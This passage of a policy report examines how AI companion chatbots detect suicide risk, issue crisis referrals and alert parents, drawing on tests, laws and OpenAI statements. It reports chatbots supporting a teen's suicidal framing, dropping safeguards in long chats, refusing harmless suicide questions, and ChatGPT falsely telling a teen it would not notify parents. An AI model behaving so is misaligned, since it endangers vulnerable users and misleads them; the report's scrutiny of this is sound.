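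The trial would need about 3,200 people at the end to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in attachment, since each feature would be on for half of them. Detecting a difference of that size between the effect on lonely users and the effect on others would take nearly 13,000 people, even if half of them were lonely. A large operator could recruit that many in a week. It would have to run the groups that get no notices in places where the law allows this, which rules out New York and, from January, Washington. It should also begin with adults and have clinicians ready to contact anyone whose mood drops sharply.

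Most people who volunteer for such a trial will know that their companion is software, so researchers would learn little from it about users like Wongbandue. To study those users, they could run short supervised sessions with people who have cognitive impairments and their carers, compare a notice that scrolls away with one that stays visible, and then ask the users who they think they were talking to.

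If the hourly notice did not change users' attachment and made lonely users feel worse, legislators should drop the notice and keep the honesty rule. If the break prompt reduced total use without sending people to another app, it could replace the hourly notice for the girl with nine short chats. She would see the prompt after her third, sixth and ninth chats.

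## Does referring users in crisis to help work?

The 12 state laws that require notices also require operators to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The usual response is a crisis referral, which directs the user to a hotline, a professional or another person. A referral helps only if the software detects the risk, the chatbot replies well and the user reaches someone who can help. Researchers have tested detection and replies many times, mostly with invented conversations, but they know very little about whether users reach help.

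### Noticing that someone is at risk

An operator can use a classifier to score each message for signs of suicide or self-harm, and have the app act when the score passes a threshold. The chatbot may also detect the danger itself, because developers train it on such conversations.

Both methods work fairly well when someone says plainly that they want to die, but teenagers often hint at it instead. For example, a boy might write on Monday that he isn't sleeping, on Wednesday that he has given his guitar to a friend, and on Friday that nobody will have to worry about him much longer. A classifier that reads one message at a time could miss all three. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) and found that they had become better at handling explicit statements but still missed such "breadcrumbs".

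*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies with similar results. In one, a researcher posing as a teenage girl wrote that she wanted to join her AI friends in eternity, and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. In another, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time when a message only implied suicidal intent. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, which offers human support by text message, so they have an interest in referrals, but they openly acknowledge how little evidence supports referring users to help.

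OpenAI has tried to detect risk that builds up slowly. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. In the boy's case, a summary of Monday's and Wednesday's messages could change how ChatGPT reads Friday's. OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. It gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

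New York's limits on memory might prevent some of these summaries, whereas Adam's Law makes an exception for safety.

### Why most alerts could be wrong

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was roughly 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. As with age prediction, even a good detector produces many false alarms when few users belong to the group it is meant to identify.

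Suppose an app has one million weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 |

The detector flags 11,335 people, and the share of correct flags is:

1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

Showing a hotline notice to nearly 10,000 people who don't need it may be acceptable, because most can ignore it. But people who see the notice too often may stop reading it.

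The same error rate is much more serious for an alert to parents. If the rates were the same among teenagers, almost nine in ten alerts would be wrong. A girl who asked for help with an essay on *Hamlet* might come home to frightened parents who believed she was suicidal. For half of the alerts to be correct, the operator would have to cut the false-flag rate from 1% to about 0.14%.

Trained reviewers could help. If they dismissed 95% of the false flags and kept 90% of the correct ones, about 71% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But they would dismiss 135 people at risk, on top of the 150 the detector missed. At five minutes per case, the work would take about 24 full-time reviewers. ChatGPT now has over a billion weekly users, so reviewing every flag at these rates would take about 24,000 reviewers. An operator of that size would need a stricter filter before human review, and would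 therefore miss more people.

OpenAI says in a footnote to its 2025 estimates that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. The footnote does not give the error rates.

### Choosing a reply

After the software detects a risk, the chatbot still has to respond well. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the person's feelings, refuse requests for harmful information and suggest professional help. In the United States, ChatGPT refers people to 988, the national suicide and crisis line.

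OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and this matters most for referrals. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. An early referral therefore doesn't show that the rest of the conversation was safe.

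Two months later, OpenAI reported that its newest models were over 95% reliable in a set of long, difficult conversations. In a separate test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose cases likely to cause failures, so its models probably do better in ordinary use. But it also decided what counted as a good reply and used an automated grader. Even careful human graders can't settle every case, since clinicians who judged replies to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

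A chatbot can also be too cautious. A teenager who asks how to support a suicidal friend needs advice as well as a crisis line number. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots refused to answer harmless questions, such as what suicide is. In another study, only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice.

When researchers asked chatbots to rate possible replies to a suicidal person, the chatbots overrated warm replies, including some that experts considered clinically inappropriate.

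### Companion apps and assistants in 2025

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 general-purpose assistants. One researcher played a teenager in three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

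| Share of conversations | Companions | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot recognised that the user needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Chatbot referred the user to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |
| Highest rating for appropriateness | 22% | 83% |
| Highest rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |

Companions did worse even on empathy, which their operators advertise. This is probably because the model continued a character's story instead of responding to a real emergency. Operators can address this by having the app drop the persona when it detects a crisis.

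The gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but Brewster and colleagues finished their analysis in July 2025, before most state crisis rules took effect. Companies have since replaced many of the models.

### The rating of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media ran the most detailed recent test of crisis replies for its October 2026 rating of ChatGPT for Teens. Its testers tried ChatGPT's teenage accounts in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts after the new version launched on 18 August. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, including many about schoolwork and friendship.

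The crisis test used 390 different mental-health prompts. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
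| A hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm and from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression, but rose from 4% to 58% for prompts about substance use. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the psychiatrists judged that none of these prompts needed them.

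Before the launch, nearly every reply to a prompt that warranted a referral asked a follow-up question, often whether the user was safe or feeling faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. Without such questions, a chatbot can't tell whether a teenager is describing something that happened last month or in the past ten minutes. In another conversation, a tester described signs of psychosis, then said they were a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget them. It replied that it had removed them from its memory, though it still suggested talking to an adult.

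ChatGPT generally refused to provide instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and the clinical reviewers thought much of what it wrote was sound. Common Sense Media still rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk", partly because it fell short of the group's 95% standard for referrals on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis or mania.

OpenAI rejected the findings, arguing that the tests don't reflect how the safeguards work in practice and that its own larger dataset shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). That increase could be real without contradicting the test, because the number of notices can also rise if more teenagers use ChatGPT or if it shows more notices to people who don't need them. To contradict the test, OpenAI would have to show what share of teenagers in crisis saw a notice.

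The finding that ChatGPT "missed" more than one in four referrals reflects a strict standard. Common Sense Media did not count a trusted adult as a resource, so a reply urging a girl to wake her mother could still count as a miss. The drop in the overall referral rate from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new teenage settings aren't necessarily the cause.

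Common Sense Media also takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it reviews, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). In this case, the funding didn't lead to a favourable rating.

Other tests from 2026 also found uneven results. Zuromski and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, sometimes showed crisis resources in lower-risk cases but missed more obvious dangers. For *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists conducted more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps. They rated one of the most popular an unacceptable risk but identified a safer design. The newest models get nearly perfect scores on some existing benchmarks, according to Zuromski and colleagues. But those benchmarks mostly use single,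 explicit messages, so they reveal little about how models handle indirect signs of risk or longer conversations.

### Whether alerts reach parents

A parent whose ChatGPT account is linked to a teenager's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or violence. Common Sense Media tested what triggers these alerts by creating more than a dozen linked accounts with no chat history. Its testers posed as four teenagers and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour, but no alert arrived.

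OpenAI replied that alerts begin only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. It updated a help page to mention the delay. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less. It didn't say how many of each, so it's unclear how much of the failure the delay explains.

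Alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure, and the other came three days after it. After the launch, the other account produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither later alert gave the time of the conversation.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. The results fit that explanation, but the linking delay combined with a system that misses most disclosures could also explain them. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what triggers an alert and how often it sends one. Faster alerts are possible, at least for a smaller service. In Common Sense Media's tests of mental-health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent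 or guardian within 15 minutes.

### The case for and against alerting parents

A parent can do things that a chatbot or a distant counsellor can't, such as sitting with a child through the night, making the home safer or driving to a hospital. Many parents don't know that their children confide in a chatbot. If a teenager has told only the chatbot about a crisis, an alert may be the only way for an adult to find out in time. Therapists who treat minors usually promise confidentiality but break it when a life is in immediate danger, and supporters of alerts can argue that operators should do the same.

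The strongest objection to alerting parents is that some parents are part of the danger. One of Common Sense Media's four invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lived with an abusive father. Her tester wrote that she would be in danger if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert might have made things worse, yet Common Sense Media counted the lack of one as a failure, as it did for the other three teenagers. An operator's risk assessment under Adam's Law should cover the possibility that an alert would endanger the child.

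Alerts may also discourage teenagers from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Zuromski and colleagues list fear of parental notification among the barriers that keep suicidal young people from seeking help. Suppose 1,000 teenagers would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and it would detect 900 of these teenagers. If a third of the 1,000 stopped confiding because of alerts, it would detect only 600, and those who stayed silent wouldn't see a hotline notice either. Nobody has measured how many teenagers would react this way.

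Keeping the alerts secret would be a poor solution. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT told a tester on a 16-year-old's linked account that it wouldn't contact parents, even though alerts were switched on. A teenager who believed this and later learned it was false might never again confide in a chatbot, or in the adult who received the alert.

OpenAI's system for adults suggests a better design. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user chooses one adult, who must accept the role. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests how to start a conversation with them. Trained staff review the case before anyone is notified, and aim to finish within an hour. The notification gives the general reason for concern but no messages from the chat.

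A version for teenagers could let them name a second adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, whom the operator would contact if the teenager said home was unsafe. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring trusted contacts for teenagers, with parental oversight. That oversight could defeat the purpose if it let an abusive parent veto the choice.

Alerts also depend on families setting them up. A teenager must agree to link accounts and can unlink them at any time. Common Sense Media argues that most families don't benefit from parental controls because they don't understand or adopt them. Operators therefore can't rely on alerts as a substitute for good replies.

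Contacting emergency services raises the same problems in a more serious form. In August 2025 OpenAI said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month Sam Altman wrote that the company would try to reach the parents of a minor who had suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't and harm was imminent. A rescue could save a life, but an operator may not know where the user is, armed officers at the door can frighten someone in crisis, and a false alarm is far more harmful than an unnecessary notice.

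### What the laws require after a disclosure

The state laws usually let operators offer a companion only if they have a crisis protocol, according to Tobey and colleagues. The laws differ in what the protocol must include.

| Law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a referral to a crisis service |
| California's SB 243 | A published protocol and, from July 2027, a yearly count of referral notices |
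| Hawaii | Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts |
| Colorado and Georgia | Further steps when signs of crisis are severe or repeated |
| Oregon | Further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if a user still expresses suicidal thoughts after a referral |

Under the simpler rules, an operator could show a hotline number and, if the user ignores it, let the conversation continue as before. Oregon addresses this weakness by requiring a clinically informed plan for what happens next. Such a plan should cover cases like the one the Raines allege, in which OpenAI's software flagged their son's messages hundreds of times and nobody acted. China's draft rules would go further and require a human employee to take over.

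California's yearly count will produce the first routine public figures, but they will be hard to interpret. The operator in the illustration would report 11,335 notices for a single week, and nobody could tell from that number that only 1,350 went to people at risk. An operator could report a large number because it detects crises well, has many users or has a poor detector.

### Whether referrals lead to help

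According to Zuromski and colleagues, text-based crisis services reduce distress in the short term for people who use them, and young people find them helpful. There isn't enough evidence to show that the services reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

Nobody knows how many people contact a service because a chatbot suggested it. Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people use the resources chatbots recommend. Operators know how often users press a hotline link, but outside researchers don't have access to those figures.

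*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from a survey of 53 US adults who had turned to AI in a mental-health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline. About a third said they turned to AI because they feared that people would judge them, and about a third because they couldn't reach a professional or a friend at the time. Zuromski and colleagues report that none of the participants described using a crisis line after a chatbot referred them to one, and that some found the referral distressing.

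Those 53 people had all chosen AI in a crisis, and most were satisfied with it, so they may be unusually reluctant to call a hotline. Only four described turning to it while actively suicidal. Many took another useful step afterwards, such as talking to a friend, which a count of hotline calls alone would miss.

People in crisis often don't follow a referral, even after speaking to a counsellor. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes a study of 654 callers whom a US crisis line had referred to health care. About two weeks later, 42% had followed the referral (77% of those already in treatment and 26% of the rest). People are probably less likely to act on a phone number in a chat window than on a referral from a sympathetic human.

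A better referral may raise that share. In 2019, the psychologist Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues tested an automated exchange on Koko, a mental-health app. It asked people in crisis what was stopping them from using a crisis service, then briefly addressed that concern. For example, someone who feared that a counsellor would send the police could learn when that happens. The exchange increased use of crisis services by 23% in relative terms, according to *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care*. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a similar trial that Dutch researchers designed for people with severe suicidal thoughts.

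A chatbot could easily hold that kind of exchange, but nobody has shown that it works when a chatbot does it. An operator could also offer a "warm handoff", which connects the user directly to a human counsellor in the same window. This would spare a frightened teenager having to call, but it needs enough counsellors and a plan for when none is free.

Such changes could matter more than better detection. If the chatbot in the illustration names a hotline to 77% of the 1,350 people it detects, and one in ten of those people contacts the hotline, about 104 people would reach help. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would add only about 10 more, while doubling the share who make contact would add 104. The one-in-ten figure is invented, because operators haven't published the real one.

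### What operators would have to publish

To show that referrals work, an operator would have to follow people from the first sign of risk to contact with help.

| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| How many flags are correct? | Clinicians' judgements of a random sample of flagged conversations |
| How many people does the detector miss? | The same judgements for conversations it did not flag |
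| Do people at risk receive a suitable reply? | Share who see a referral, including late in long conversations |
| Do they use it? | Share who press the link, and share who reach a counsellor |
| Does it help? | Distress and safety some days later, and whether they found other support |
| Do parental alerts help? | Accuracy, delay, what the parent did, and whether the teenager felt safe and kept confiding |

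Missed cases would be the hardest to count. In the illustration, the detector misses 150 of the almost 990,000 people it does not flag, or about one in 6,600. Clinicians who read 10,000 random unflagged conversations would expect to find only one or two missed cases. They would learn more by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold, then adjusting the totals for the uneven sampling.

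It is also hard for operators to confirm that a user reached a counsellor, because they see only that someone pressed a link. A crisis service could report how many people arrived through each app without naming them. Follow-up surveys would need users' consent and would miss many of the people in the greatest trouble, so operators should publish how many didn't respond.

Operators could learn fastest by comparing types of referral. An operator could randomly assign consenting adults in crisis to receive a hotline number, a number and a short conversation about what is stopping them from calling, or a direct connection to a counsellor. Everyone would receive a referral, and the crisis service could count how many people from each group made contact. If the direct connection worked best for adults, researchers could then test it with teenagers, with clinicians supervising and a plan for those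 who can't safely involve their parents.
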